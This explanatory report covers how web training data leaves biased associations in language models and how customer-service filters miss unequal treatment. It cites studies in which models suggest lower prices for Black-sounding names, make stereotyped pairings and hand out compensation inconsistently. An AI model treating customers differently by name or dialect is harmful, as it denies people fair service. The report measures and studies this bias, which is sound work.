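# Bias from web training data in customer-facing language models, and whether output filters remove it

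## What counts as bias when a language model answers customers

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Companies use these models to answer customers who have a question about a bill, want to change a booking or are complaining about a late order. Developers build a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus, mostly from the web. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, be helpful and avoid harmful answers.

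Web text reflects its writers' prejudices, and models learn some of them. The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) traces stereotypes and derogatory language in model output to training on largely uncurated internet data. The underlying fault is a biased association, a learned link between a social group and a trait, role or outcome that makes the model favour one group over another without a relevant reason. Post-training may weaken this link or leave it in place.

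Many companies therefore check a model's answers after it writes them and before customers see them. Any such check is a post-generation filter. Often it is a guardrail model, a separate model that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. A filter can let biased text through (a false negative) or flag acceptable text (a false positive). The UK government's guidance note *LLM Bias* rates customer service chatbots as high risk because their output reaches large audiences without human review. It describes filters that suppress a flagged answer and filters that send it to a person for a decision.

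### From the customer's message to the reply

*Follow the Prompt Journey*, a training course from the customer relations software company Salesforce, traces one message through the company's system. A customer called Dennis Maxfield cannot upgrade his credit card and asks whether some cards need a minimum credit score. The software places his message in a prompt template, a block of standing instructions with blanks in it. The instructions tell the model to act as an agent of the card company, ask for details and offer no specific solutions. The software fills the blanks from the customer record with Maxfield's name, his firm, his street address and how long he has been a customer (five years). A search then adds a passage from a help article about credit scores. The model receives all of this as a single piece of text.

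Salesforce's *Follow the Response Journey* describes how machine learning models check a draft reply for toxic content in five categories (violence, sexual content, profanity, hate and physical harm). None of these categories covers unequal treatment of customers. The models combine the results into one score between 0 and 1, which goes back to the application with the draft. A human employee can then accept, edit or ignore the reply.

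Other systems let the model deal with customers directly, without an employee in between, and give it more to do. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a deployed workflow that gathers help articles, customer record fields, fixed business rules and memory of earlier exchanges. The model then chooses whether to answer, ask a clarifying question or hand the customer over to a person. *PolicyGuard* (2026) covers models that book flights, modify orders and send payment requests under a written company policy included in the prompt. A system like this takes actions, such as issuing a refund, as well as writing text, and a filter may well check only the text.

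### Where a group cue gets in

A biased association affects a customer only when something in the input hints at who the customer is, most obviously a name. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an OpenAI study of its own models, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2025) found that ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats. Sometimes the user had typed it, for instance in a résumé, but more often the system had kept it from an earlier message or conversation. A company's system can supply the name from the start, as the Salesforce template does in its first line.

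An address in the customer's record may also point to income or ethnicity, and a purchase history to age, sex or religion. The customer's writing can reveal background too, for example through dialect. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) uses the term "implicit personalization" for a model inferring a user's background from the wording of a prompt and adjusting its answer to match. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites research in which models were more likely to recommend less prestigious jobs to speakers of marginalized dialects. Wording may also affect which help article the search returns, so that two customers with the same problem start from different documents.

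Bias can also enter more slowly, through stored memory. According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), ChatGPT forms a memory when the user asks for one or when the model picks out something as potentially relevant, and the memory carries over into later chats. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) tested models' emotional understanding with user profiles stored in memory. Performance changed significantly in 11 of 15 models, nearly always for the worse, and answers changed more often for disadvantaged profiles than for advantaged ones. Emotional understanding is a different task from handling refunds and deliveries, but a model that handles complaints has to judge how upset someone is and why.

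Salesforce's software can replace names, addresses and card numbers with placeholders before sending the text to an outside model. This is meant to protect privacy, but it also removes the name as a cue. In the worked example, the masked prompt still mentions Maxfield's five years as a customer and keeps Maxfield's writing style. Salesforce says this masking is currently disabled for agents, its products that act more independently.

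Gallegos and colleagues define "fairness through unawareness" as giving the same output whether or not the input contains explicit group identifiers. A system can meet that standard and still treat groups differently through proxies such as postcodes, and Gallegos and colleagues class this as indirect discrimination.

### Two kinds of harm

Researchers use the word "bias" to mean different things. Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020), in *Language (Technology) is Power*, reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found their reasoning often vague or inconsistent. Some papers used "racial bias" to mean prejudice expressed in a text, while others used it to mean prejudice against the person who wrote the text. A company's customer-service model can likewise insult a group in its reply or treat the customer who is asking unfairly, and a check built for the first problem may do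 nothing about the second.

Blodgett and colleagues sorted the papers by an older division between representational and allocational harm. Representational harm comes from how an answer portrays a group, for example through a stereotype or an insult. Suppose a customer of 70 asks how to set up a router and the reply suggests finding a younger relative to do it. The answer repeats a stereotype about older people and technology, although nobody has refused the customer anything.

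Allocational harm occurs when a customer gets something worse, such as a worse price, a refused refund or less useful help. Suppose two people return the same faulty kettle after the same number of days, and the system gives one a refund and the other store credit because of a cue in the second customer's record. The second customer is harmed even if both replies are friendly and well written.

The border between representational and allocational harms is not fixed. Gallegos and colleagues count "disparate system performance", such as poorer understanding of some dialects, as a representational harm. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, put quality of service in its own category. In customer service, it makes most sense to count worse help as an allocational harm, because the customer loses out in much the same way as when a refund is refused.

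A learned stereotype can also lead to allocational harm. A model that associates a group with dishonesty might turn down more of that group's claims without writing anything offensive. Researchers were slow to follow this through. Blodgett and colleagues found that 21% of the 146 papers they reviewed gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four proposed a technique for measuring or reducing it, compared with 58 for stereotyping. Their review covers papers up to May 2020, and researchers have since tested language models on decisions such as loan approval and résumé screening.

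### One answer, or two side by side

A reviewer could recognize the bias in the reply about the router without seeing any other reply. The offer of store credit for the kettle looks like ordinary company policy unless the reviewer compares it with the refund.

Eloundou and colleagues give an example from ordinary chat in which a user asks for "5 simple projects for ece", an abbreviation that can stand for early childhood education or for electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT suggested engineering projects 95% of the time when the stored name was Anthony, but the split was close to even when it was Ashley. Either list would be a good answer, and neither user would have reason to suspect that the name had affected it. Across their data, the researchers found no statistically significant differences between name groups in qualities such as accuracy and clarity, so this kind of bias can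 exist in answers of equal quality.

Finding bias takes a counterfactual test that runs the same request twice, changes only a group cue such as the name, and compares the results. For yes-or-no decisions, the flip rate is the share of these pairs in which the decision changes. The group gap is the difference between two groups of customers in the rate of some outcome, such as being offered a refund. The flip rate can be high even when the group gap is zero, if changing the name flips decisions often but equally in both directions.

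Both have counterparts in the formal literature. Gallegos and colleagues define invariance as the requirement that a model's outputs match, under some chosen measure, when one group is swapped for another in the input. Their definition of group fairness sets a limit on the gap:

|M(G) − M(G′)| ≤ ε

M is a chosen outcome rate, G and G′ are two groups, and ε is the largest acceptable difference in M between them. Someone has to decide which outcome to equalise, such as refunds, and how large a gap to accept. Gallegos and colleagues acknowledge that these choices are subjective.

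A single pair of answers proves very little, because models usually have some randomness in their output and the same customer might get a different reply on a second try. Eloundou and colleagues consider a case where Ashley and Anthony are each equally likely to get an answer about education or one about engineering. A quarter of random pairs would still give education to Ashley and engineering to Anthony by chance, so they subtract the rate of the reverse pairing. *Compared to What?* (2026) also objects that older tests tacitly attributed any difference between paired outputs to the group cue. Models also react to harmless rewording, so the paper uses paraphrases of the same request as a baseline.

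A difference can also have a good reason. If one customer returned a kettle a month later than the other, or had already made three claims that year, the policy may require unequal results. A counterfactual test therefore holds everything else constant.

### Two complaints and one voucher

Two customers of a food delivery company might place identical orders that arrive equally late, then send identical complaints. The only difference is a cue to group membership, such as the name on the account. Both customers get a quick, polite reply with an apology, but only one is offered a voucher.

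*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar set-up. It simulates food delivery disputes at the Chinese company Meituan, including complaints about late deliveries, with profiles drawn from real business data. Under the prompt, the model has "final authority and discretion" over vouchers, and no user is owed one. The model outputs a reply and a separate action, either "chat" or "voucher". The published prompt has no field for the customer's name, so any cue to the customer's group would have to come from the conversation or the order.

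Models differ in how freely they use this discretion. In the harder of two test settings, GPT-4.1 issued a voucher in 70% of conversations and Qwen3-235B in about 92%, while the company's target was under 30%. Gao and colleagues then trained a smaller model to respect the budget, which lowered its rate to 27.5% and left simulated customers more satisfied. The training improved cost control, but it is still unclear which customers receive the remaining vouchers.

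Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, found a similar spread in 2,500 simulated complaints across five industries. For ride-hailing and delivery, the most generous model offered on average more than six times as much goodwill compensation as the least generous. Offers also came early. Qwen3-32B made its first offer in its opening reply in 92% of conversations, when the customer had disclosed less than a fifth of the relevant information. Models tended to stay passive with passive customers and concede too much to aggressive ones. Neither study compared social groups, so neither is evidence of bias. They do show that these decisions are loosely constrained and often made before the model has the relevant information, and a cue in the customer record could influence them.

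OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* separates third-person fairness, which concerns institutions using AI to make decisions about others, from first-person fairness, which concerns effects on the person using the chatbot. This distinction does not quite fit the customer with the late dinner, who is both the chatbot's user and the subject of a company's decision.

A filter that scores each reply for toxicity before it goes out would find nothing to flag in two polite apologies, so it would not change who gets the voucher. If the filter passes the reply that offers no voucher, that is hardly a false negative in the usual sense, since the text contains no bias to detect. A check on actions would not necessarily do better. The verifier in *PolicyGuard* checks procedure, such as whether the agent confirmed a customer's identity before issuing a refund, and under a policy that leaves vouchers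 to the model's discretion, both conversations could pass.

The two customers are affected by the residual bias, which is the bias that remains in the replies they receive after filtering. It may differ from the bias in the model's drafts, because a filter that blocks or rewrites a reply can remove an offer along with the wording, or replace the reply with a standard response. The filter may do this more often to one group of customers than to another.

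## How web text leaves biased associations in a model, and what later training changes

### From predicting words to preferring them

During pretraining, a model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually follows in the corpus slightly more probable in that context. Training a large model repeats this over trillions of tokens.

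The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Over many examples, the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus. Suppose "The nurse said that" is followed by "she" in 90 cases out of 100 and by "he" in the other ten. The best prediction is then 90% for "she" and 10% for "he". The same training teaches a model both that "you" often follows "thank" and which adjectives tend to follow the name of a nationality.

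Exact phrases seldom repeat, so a model also has to learn looser patterns, such as which words tend to appear in the same passage as the name of a group. A standard measure of this is pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(a,b) = log[p(a,b) / (p(a)p(b))]

Here p(a) is the share of passages containing the word a, p(b) is the share containing b, and p(a,b) is the share containing both. If the two words occur independently, p(a,b) equals p(a)p(b) and the PMI is zero. A positive PMI means they appear together more often than they would by chance.

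As an invented example, take a corpus of one million passages, 4,000 of which contain the word "fraud".

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Passages that mention the group | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Of these, passages that also contain "fraud" | 80 | 80 |
| Number that chance would produce | 80 | 20 |
| PMI with "fraud" (logarithm to base 2) | 0 | 2 |

The raw counts are equal, but group B appears much less often overall, so 80 shared passages is four times what chance would produce. An equivalent form of the formula is log[p(b|a) / p(b)], where p(b|a) is the share of passages containing a that also contain b. To predict this corpus well, a model therefore has to make "fraud" more probable after a mention of group B.

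PMI does not account for what the passages say. An article about banks wrongly suspecting group B of fraud adds to the count just as an accusation does. Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, encountered this problem in a sample of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much pretraining text. They ranked words by how much more often they appeared with one ethnic group than with others, and the top words for "arab" were mostly names of places and nationalities. They then added a classifier that labels how each sentence portrays the group. The negative list for "arab" now included "terrorist" and "bomb", while the positive list included "generosity" and "hospitality". The negative associations also extended beyond minorities. White people had by far the largest share of negative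 sentences, at over 20%, with "supremacist" and "racists" at the top of the list.

### Most of the measured bias arrives early

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of when models pick up these associations. It evaluates more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model that developers save partway through training. Most come from OLMo 2 and Pythia, two families of open models with public training data.

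The main tests consist of sentence pairs that differ in a word or two. One sentence fits a stereotype ("Italy is known for being full of lazy people") and the other reverses it ("diligent" in place of "lazy"). The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after an adjustment for length. A score of 50% means no overall preference. Yahia and colleagues used two sets of English pairs, CrowS-Pairs (1,677 pairs) and StereoSet (2,106). These are the CrowS-Pairs scores for the version of OLMo 2 with one billion parameters:

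| Point in training | All pairs | Race | Gender | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.1% | 52.6% | 56.9% | 20.7% |
| 0.5% of pretraining | 54.9% | 55.5% | 59.7% | 34.2% |
| 6.8% of pretraining | 58.1% | 58.5% | 63.4% | 43.2% |
| End of pretraining | 59.7% | 59.4% | 64.7% | 43.2% |
| End of mid-training | 59.7% | 60.0% | 62.2% | 43.2% |
| After post-training | 59.7% | 56.3% | 65.6% | 44.1% |

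Mid-training is a shorter stage between pretraining and post-training that uses selected data. The overall score rose by 13.6 percentage points, about 12 of them in the first 6.8% of pretraining. The model's general ability to predict text also improved steeply over that period. Yahia and colleagues found the same early rise and later plateau in the larger OLMo 2 models and in Pythia.

The religion column shows that these scores need careful reading. Before training, the model's parameters are random, so it cannot have learned any stereotype, yet it prefers the stereotyped sentence in only 20.7% of religion pairs. That must come from the wording of the pairs, such as word length. After training, the religion score is still below 50%, which would formally count as a preference against the stereotype, even though the score has more than doubled.

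Yahia and colleagues also tested whether the bias tracks word associations in the training corpus. For each pair, they calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between the group word and the stereotyped word, then subtracted the PMI between the group word and the stereotyped word's opposite. They counted two words as co-occurring if they were within 40 words of each other. They then checked whether the model leaned further toward the stereotype on pairs with larger differences, adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. There was no positive correlation before training. From step 2,000 onward, the correlation was positive and statistically significant on both sets of pairs, for both OLMo 2 and Pythia, and it persisted through post-training.

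This fits the co-occurrence account well, but it is a correlation, and the researchers offer the account as a conjecture. A stronger test would be to change the counts in the corpus, retrain the model and check whether its preferences change.

### Changing the corpus

Models trained on the same text can score differently because of the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training text. Yahia and colleagues compared ten small Pythia models that differ only in their seed. Overall bias scores barely differed, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. Scores for physical appearance ranged from 45.8% to 65.3%, but that category has only 72 pairs, so the gap between the lowest and highest scores is 14 pairs.

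Researchers studied the effect of training data using 25 one-billion-parameter models that had the same design but different mixes of web pages, books, code and other text. The results were mixed. Leaving Reddit out of Dolma, a corpus for training open models, brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests but moved the race scores in opposite directions. The overall CrowS-Pairs score rose from 56.2% to 56.3%.

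Filtering for quality also had inconsistent effects. Keeping only the top tenth of documents, as ranked by a quality classifier, raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one web corpus and lowered it by 1.85 for another. The largest drop, from 59.2% to 52.0%, came from a stricter selection with a classifier for educational text, though the StereoSet score fell only from 61.9% to 60.0%. Each CrowS-Pairs score has a margin of error of about 2.4 points, so many of the smaller differences could be noise. Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining, but their recipes give little guidance on how to do it.

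Changes that target bias directly may work better than general filtering. For *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) trained small models from scratch on about 100 million words. When they deleted the toxic and hateful sentences, about 3.4% of the corpus, measured bias fell significantly and language performance dropped slightly. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance just as much but did not reduce bias as much, so the toxic content itself seems to matter. Having a large language model rewrite the toxic sentences in milder terms helped surprisingly little. The researchers suggest that the rewriting may have introduced that model's own biases.

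Trhlik and colleagues also balanced the corpus by adding a gender-switched copy of every sentence that contained a gendered term. This clearly reduced bias, while duplicating random sentences reduced it only slightly. The results are encouraging and properly controlled, but the models are tiny and of an older type that learns mainly by filling in missing words. The researchers present these models as a way to find promising methods using little compute before anyone tries them at full scale.

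Udagawa and colleagues removed negative sentences from their Common Crawl sample until at most 1% of the sentences about each group were negative. The probability of "terrorist" in a sentence about Arabs fell to 46% of its earlier value, and words such as "hospitality" became slightly more common. They did not train a model on the filtered text, so it is unknown how much of this change a model would pick up.

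### African American Language in web corpora

Corpus builders also influence which ways of writing a model is trained on. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) looked for African American Language in 12 open pretraining corpora. African American Language is a variety of English with its own consistent grammar, spoken by many but not all African Americans and by some other people. Its features include the habitual "be" in "He be driving" and the missing verb in "He at home".

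A classifier found the variety in 0.007% to 0.18% of documents, depending on the corpus, and in only 0.0009% of documents in a corpus restricted to educational text. These figures are probably too high. Three native speakers with training in linguistics checked a sample of texts and found features of the variety in only 23% of those where the classifier was more than 90% confident. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or of artists such as Lil Wayne. The classifier's developers built it on Twitter posts, so it may also miss some genuine examples on other kinds of page.

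Much of the text that the corpora do contain poorly reflects how people speak. In C4, a widely used corpus drawn from Common Crawl, about 12% of the documents that the classifier picked out overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics. The annotators thought that 51% of the texts with features of the variety were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of those texts did not seem to be written by a human, and others came from companies imitating the style on social media. The annotators also rated about a quarter of the C4 texts as reinforcing stereotypes, but they hardly agreed on which ones, so that figure deserves little weight.

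C4's builders dropped any page containing a word from a blocklist of obscene or offensive terms. Deas and colleagues compared the corpus with and without this filter. It cut the number of documents from 395 million to 365 million, a loss of about 8%, but documents that a classifier labelled as African American Language fell from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%. The filter partly worked, since annotators found inappropriate and stereotyped texts less often in the filtered version. It also changed which grammatical features were common. A missing verb was the most common feature in the unfiltered texts but was far less prominent in the filtered ones.

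More recent filters use models to score each document for language, toxicity or quality. Deas and colleagues tested 16 of them on web pages, and 13 were more likely to keep pages in White Mainstream English, their term for the variety associated with white Americans, than pages in African American Language. The two sets of pages were not matched for subject or genre, so some filters may have been reacting to lyrics or informal chat as well as to dialect. In a separate comparison within African American Language, 11 of the 16 filters favoured transcripts of natural conversation over lyrics and tweets, but such transcripts are rare online, so filters have few of them to keep.

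A model trained on these corpora has few examples of someone using the dialect to explain a billing problem, and a fair share of its examples come from song lyrics and advertising. If models learn associations from what appears together in their training text, this model would learn to link the dialect with the subjects and tone of lyrics and advertising. Deas and colleagues did not train models to test this.

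### What post-training leaves in place

Post-training made almost no difference to OLMo 2's overall score in the table. The model preferred the stereotyped sentence in 1,002 of the 1,677 pairs before post-training and in 1,001 after. But the race score fell by nearly four points, while the scores for gender and nationality rose.

Yahia and colleagues then examined the models' internal workings with a method called activation patching. Activations are the numbers that a model computes for each token at each of its layers as it processes a text. The method runs each sentence three times:

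1. In the clean run, the model processes the sentence normally and the researchers record its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the group word, such as "Italy", to blur the cue.
3. In the patched run, they keep the noise but restore one of the recorded activations.

They measure the model's preference in each run as the average difference in log probability between the stereotyped and the reversed sentences. The effect of the restored activation is then:

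(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A value of 1 means that restoring one activation brings back all of the preference that the noise removed, and 0 means that it brings back none. In three model families, restoring the group word's activation at the first layer recovered between 58% and 82% of the preference, with similar values before and after post-training. The researchers also swapped activations between the pretrained and post-trained models. At that position, the values differed by no more than 0.024 from those with the model's own activations. They conclude that post-training preserves the internal representation of the bias.

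The result is less striking than it sounds, because post-training changed the parameters so little that swapping activations between the two models was likely to work. In the Qwen2.5 model, the parameters before and after had a typical similarity of 0.9999, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. The noise also removed only part of the preference, about 40% for gender in the pretrained OLMo 2. Some of the remaining preference may have little to do with the group, for instance if one adjective is more common than the other.

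The study has wider limits too. Its largest model has 13 billion parameters, and the patching experiments used models of only 1 to 1.5 billion. Sentence pairs measure which text a model assigns a higher probability, not what it would write to a customer. Yahia and colleagues also tried multiple-choice questions, but the smaller models strongly favored particular answer letters, which could hide any bias in the answers.

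### Direct questions and indirect tests

Psychologists distinguish explicit bias, which people express when asked about a group, from implicit bias, which shows up in tasks that do not ask for an opinion. Researchers use the same terms for language models. If post-training removed biased associations, both kinds of bias should decline.

Two influential papers suggested that later training does not remove biased associations. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave several models the same content in African American English and Standard American English. According to a commentary by Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, the models described African Americans positively when asked directly. But when dialect was the only cue, they were more likely to assign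 the African American English speaker a lower-status job, convict that speaker of a crime and choose a death sentence. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai and colleagues (2025) adapted a psychological word-association test and found a similar gap across several social categories.

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested Meta's Llama 3 70B for explicit and implicit bias before and after post-training. Their explicit prompts asked how far the model agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver". Their implicit prompts asked it to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". Post-training cut biased answers to the explicit prompts from 49.6% to 8.1%. On the implicit prompts, where random pairing would give 50%, biased answers rose from 64.1% to 91.4%.

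Sun and colleagues looked for the cause in a smaller Llama 3 model. They copied its activations for "black" and "white" from the pairing task into a question about whether a word refers to race or to color. The post-trained model leaned toward color, about as much as when the original prompt explicitly defined the words as colors. The pretrained model barely leaned either way. The researchers suggest that post-training teaches a model to avoid racist output when race is clearly the subject, but that this training doesn't take effect when the model treats the words as colors. In support of this, inserting activations from a text that was plainly about race reduced biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%.

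Some of this may not be racial bias. A model that treats "black" as a color may pair it with "revolver" because revolvers are often black. Sun and colleagues count the pairing as biased because a reader could plausibly take it as racial. The results were quite different when the implicit prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake, which are closer to what a company's system would hold. With names, the post-trained model gave biased answers only 38.5% of the time, which is below chance.

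Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit vs. Implicit*, tested six post-trained models for stereotypes about age, disability and race, and for three kinds of gender stereotype. In the implicit test, a model completed a sentence by choosing two words from a list of ten, five for each of two groups. The sentence linked one chosen word to a positive word and the other to a negative word, or linked each to a different occupation. In the explicit test, the model rated how much it agreed with the stereotyped version of the sentence. For gender and occupations, GPT-4o's completions matched the stereotype 97% of the time, but it agreed with the stereotype only 26% of the time. For disability, the figures were 86% and 5%.

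These two scales are not directly comparable. A model that always answers "neutral" scores zero on the explicit test. On the implicit test, picking two words at random would match the stereotype 28% of the time, and picking one word from each group in random order would match it 50% of the time. The implicit scores for race, which ranged from 27% to 46% across the six models, are therefore poor evidence of a racial stereotype. The scores for gender and occupation, from 73% to 100%, are much harder to explain by chance. All six models date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

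Zhao and colleagues also post-trained two small Llama 3.2 models, using a public dataset of human preferences about harmless answers. Explicit bias fell to nearly zero as training went on, while implicit bias stayed within a fixed range. Like Sun and colleagues, they found that ordinary post-training does little to reduce implicit bias, but they did not reproduce the sharp increase that Sun and colleagues found. That increase may be specific to the words "black" and "white", or to Meta's much more extensive post-training.

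Among Llama models that had been pretrained but not post-trained, larger models showed less explicit bias but more implicit bias. The largest, with 405 billion parameters, scored 3% on the explicit test and about 72% on the implicit one. Its post-trained version scored higher on the explicit test, averaging about 21% across the six categories, so post-training cannot be the only reason that models give unbiased answers to direct questions.

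### When later training does reduce bias

Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that post-training teaches a model to state the unbiased answer, but that the biased association can still influence its decisions. Substantial evidence supports this, though some results do not fit. OpenAI's study of user names in ChatGPT, for instance, found that post-training reduced harmful stereotypes in the answers, and the result for names in *Aligned but Blind* is consistent with that finding.

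Later training can also reduce implicit bias when developers design it to do so. Sun and colleagues trained their smaller Llama model on just 431 examples of ambiguous questions containing "black" and "white", with answers that treat the words as racial terms. Biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 42.4%. When the researchers restricted the training to the model's earlier layers, biased answers also fell from 46.5% to 26.4% on a separate set of questions about Black and white people. This version failed to give a clear answer 3.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% before the training. Training all the layers raised that figure to 16.8%, which would be a serious problem in a customer-service model.

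Part of the disagreement comes from what each test can detect. Yahia and colleagues scored plain sentences outside any conversation, but developers design post-training to shape answers in a conversation. A model could keep an association in its parameters and rarely express it in a reply, so scoring plain sentences could overstate the bias in its replies. Direct questions can understate bias, because a model that refuses to answer or stays neutral looks unbiased even if the association remains.

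How much post-training reduces bias in a customer-service model probably depends largely on how clearly the text signals the customer's group. A name like DeShawn may be a clear enough signal for post-training to have an effect. Dialect is a less obvious signal, and Hofmann and colleagues found severe bias in response to it even after post-training. Their tests concerned jobs and criminal trials, so they do not show how large the effect would be on refund decisions.

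## Bias measured in customer-facing tasks

Researchers have tested language models on several tasks a company might give them, including answering questions, suggesting prices and scoring phone calls. Little of this evidence comes from live customer service. Most of the studies use invented customers. In two cases researchers ran the models on real material, from ChatGPT users and contact-center calls, but only after the conversations had taken place. The results show how a model's output changes with a name or another sign of a person's group, but not how many real customers are treated worse.

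### Ordinary conversation

OpenAI's study of user names in ChatGPT comes closest to everyday use. Eloundou and colleagues took the first message from real chats and had six models answer it again with different names stored in the system. The names suggested the user's gender and one of four racial or ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic or White). They left out the rest of each chat because a different first answer might have changed what the user wrote next. The newest of the six models date from late 2024.

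The researchers used GPT-4o as a judge model because there were far too many answers for people to read. For each request, they gave it two answers and three options to choose from: giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, the reverse would be, or neither would. They did not include which answer had gone to which name. When they tried including this, the model classified nearly every difference as harmful, and often did so again after they swapped the labels.

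The score is the share of pairs that fit a harmful stereotype minus the share that fit it in reverse. Eloundou and colleagues report gender scores below 0.1% on random English prompts. Scores were higher on tasks that gave the model more freedom and highest on story writing, where GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, scored over 2%. The other five models scored below 1% on every task. In the stories, the main character tended to have the gender that the user's name suggested.

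Scores for race were lower than those for gender in most areas, though slightly higher for travel. The race scores are also less reliable, and could be too high or too low, because the judge's ratings matched human ratings less closely. For gender stereotypes, the judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.86 with the average human rating. For race, the correlation was 0.75 for comparisons of Asian with White names, 0.67 for Black with White names and only 0.34 for Hispanic with White names.

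The judge also found differences too small to notice in any one answer. In 100,000 pairs of answers from GPT-4o mini, it rated the answer for the user with the woman's name as simpler 53% of the time, and the answer for the user with the man's name as more technical 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Human raters agreed only weakly with the judge about features like these, so the judge itself may have produced part of the gap.

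The researchers compared models before and after reinforcement learning, a post-training method that rewards preferred answers, and found roughly 3 to 12 times less bias afterwards. In one example, users named Melissa and Anthony both asked "What is 44:4". Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o mini's response to Melissa described a ratio of adults to infants, while its response to Anthony described chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The finished model gave both users the same answer, that 44 divided by 4 is 11. The researchers point out that a single pair proves nothing, but it suggests that post-training could reduce bias by making the model more likely to give the right answer, which leaves less room for the name to influence the response.

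These numbers are reassuring, with some reservations, for a company that wants a model to answer questions. The test changes only the name in a message, so it misses any bias triggered by how people write. Small changes in wording can also matter as much as the name. In the study's example about "ece" projects, there was a wide gap between the responses for Ashley and Anthony when the user asked for "5" projects, and none when the user asked for "some". The study covers only what ChatGPT writes for its users, whereas a company's model may also decide what its customers get.

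### Library help desks

Library staff answer questions from the public much as a company's help desk does. In *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services*, Wang, Bradley and colleagues (2025) had six models reply to emails as librarians. Each email asked for articles on a special collection, for the origin of a sports team's name, or for a city's population in 1963 and 1993. Each ended with a name that suggested the sender's sex and race or ethnicity, and with a role such as student or professor.

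To look for bias, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the sender's group from the word counts in each reply. If a classifier does no better than chance, the language model's choice of words probably doesn't depend much on the group. If it does better, the researchers can check which words predicted the group.

The researchers found no sign that any of the six models treated people differently by race or ethnicity. One model showed a minor stereotyped difference for women. The models adjusted their formality and vocabulary to the sender's role, which the researchers consider normal professional behavior.

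Wang, Clark and Peña (2026), in *Responsible Intelligence in Practice*, repeated the test with three small open models and added requests to public libraries. The library requests were for help signing and returning a form by email, uploading a résumé or recovering a lost email password, which is much closer to ordinary technical support. With 2,500 replies per model, they again found no compelling difference by race. One model's replies differed slightly by sex, mainly in the greeting.

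Human librarians have done worse than the models. Wang and colleagues cite a 2006 audit in which emails signed with African American or Arab-sounding names got less complete and less courteous replies than those with Caucasian-sounding names. A 2021 study of British libraries found a similar gap between "Black African" and "White British" senders. Nobody tested the librarians and the models under the same conditions, so the comparison is rough. Still, a company that replaces staff with a model should compare the two, and on this task the model might well show less bias.

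The cue for race was fairly weak, though. In the 2026 study, the researchers chose first names without regard to race and relied on surnames to signal it, using census data on the race of people with each surname. Many surnames are common among both Black and White Americans, so some of the names would have given a model very little indication of race. Word counts can also miss differences in quality, such as instructions in the wrong order. Factual questions, such as what a city's population was in 1963, have the same answer whoever asks, so they leave little room for bias.

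### Prices, products and sales messages

Names had a much larger effect when a model had to suggest a price. Stanford HAI's *Why Large Language Models Like ChatGPT Treat Black- and White-Sounding Names Differently* (2024) interviews the law professor Julian Nyarko about an audit he did with Amit Haim and Alejandro Salinas. They asked GPT-4 how much to offer for a used bicycle. It suggested about $150 when the seller had a white-sounding name, such as Logan Becker, and $75 when the name was Black-sounding, such as Jamal Washington. The gap for cars was proportionally smaller, at $18,000 against $16,000. The audit used 42 prompt templates and several models. Names associated with Black women got the worst results overall.

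Some results went against this pattern. The models tended to rate Black basketball players above white ones. Race made no difference when the models predicted who would win a chess match, although they picked men more often than women.

Nyarko attributes the price gap to the training text. If Black sellers' cars tend to sell for less on the classified-ads site Craigslist, a model trained on its ads will tend to suggest a lower price after a Black-sounding name. When the prompt describes the car only as "any car", the name is the only specific information the model can use to set a price.

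Specifying a 2015 Toyota Corolla in the prompt sometimes narrowed the gap, but extra description widened it in some scenarios. Giving a relevant number consistently narrowed it. When the prompt gave the car's value in Kelley Blue Book, a standard American price guide, as $15,000, the model gave the same answer for every name.

In these prompts the name belonged to the seller, and the user was the buyer. A company that buys used phones or cars from the public is in the user's position, so the person who gets the lower offer would be its customer. A system that looks up each item in a price list would give the model the kind of number that closed the gap in the audit. The dollar amounts were measured on models from early 2024, so they are weak evidence about current ones. Nyarko notes that earlier studies asked models yes-or-no questions about hiring and got mixed results, whereas asking for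 a number gave clearer results. This matters for testing customer-facing models too, because a model could offer compensation to every customer and still offer some of them less.

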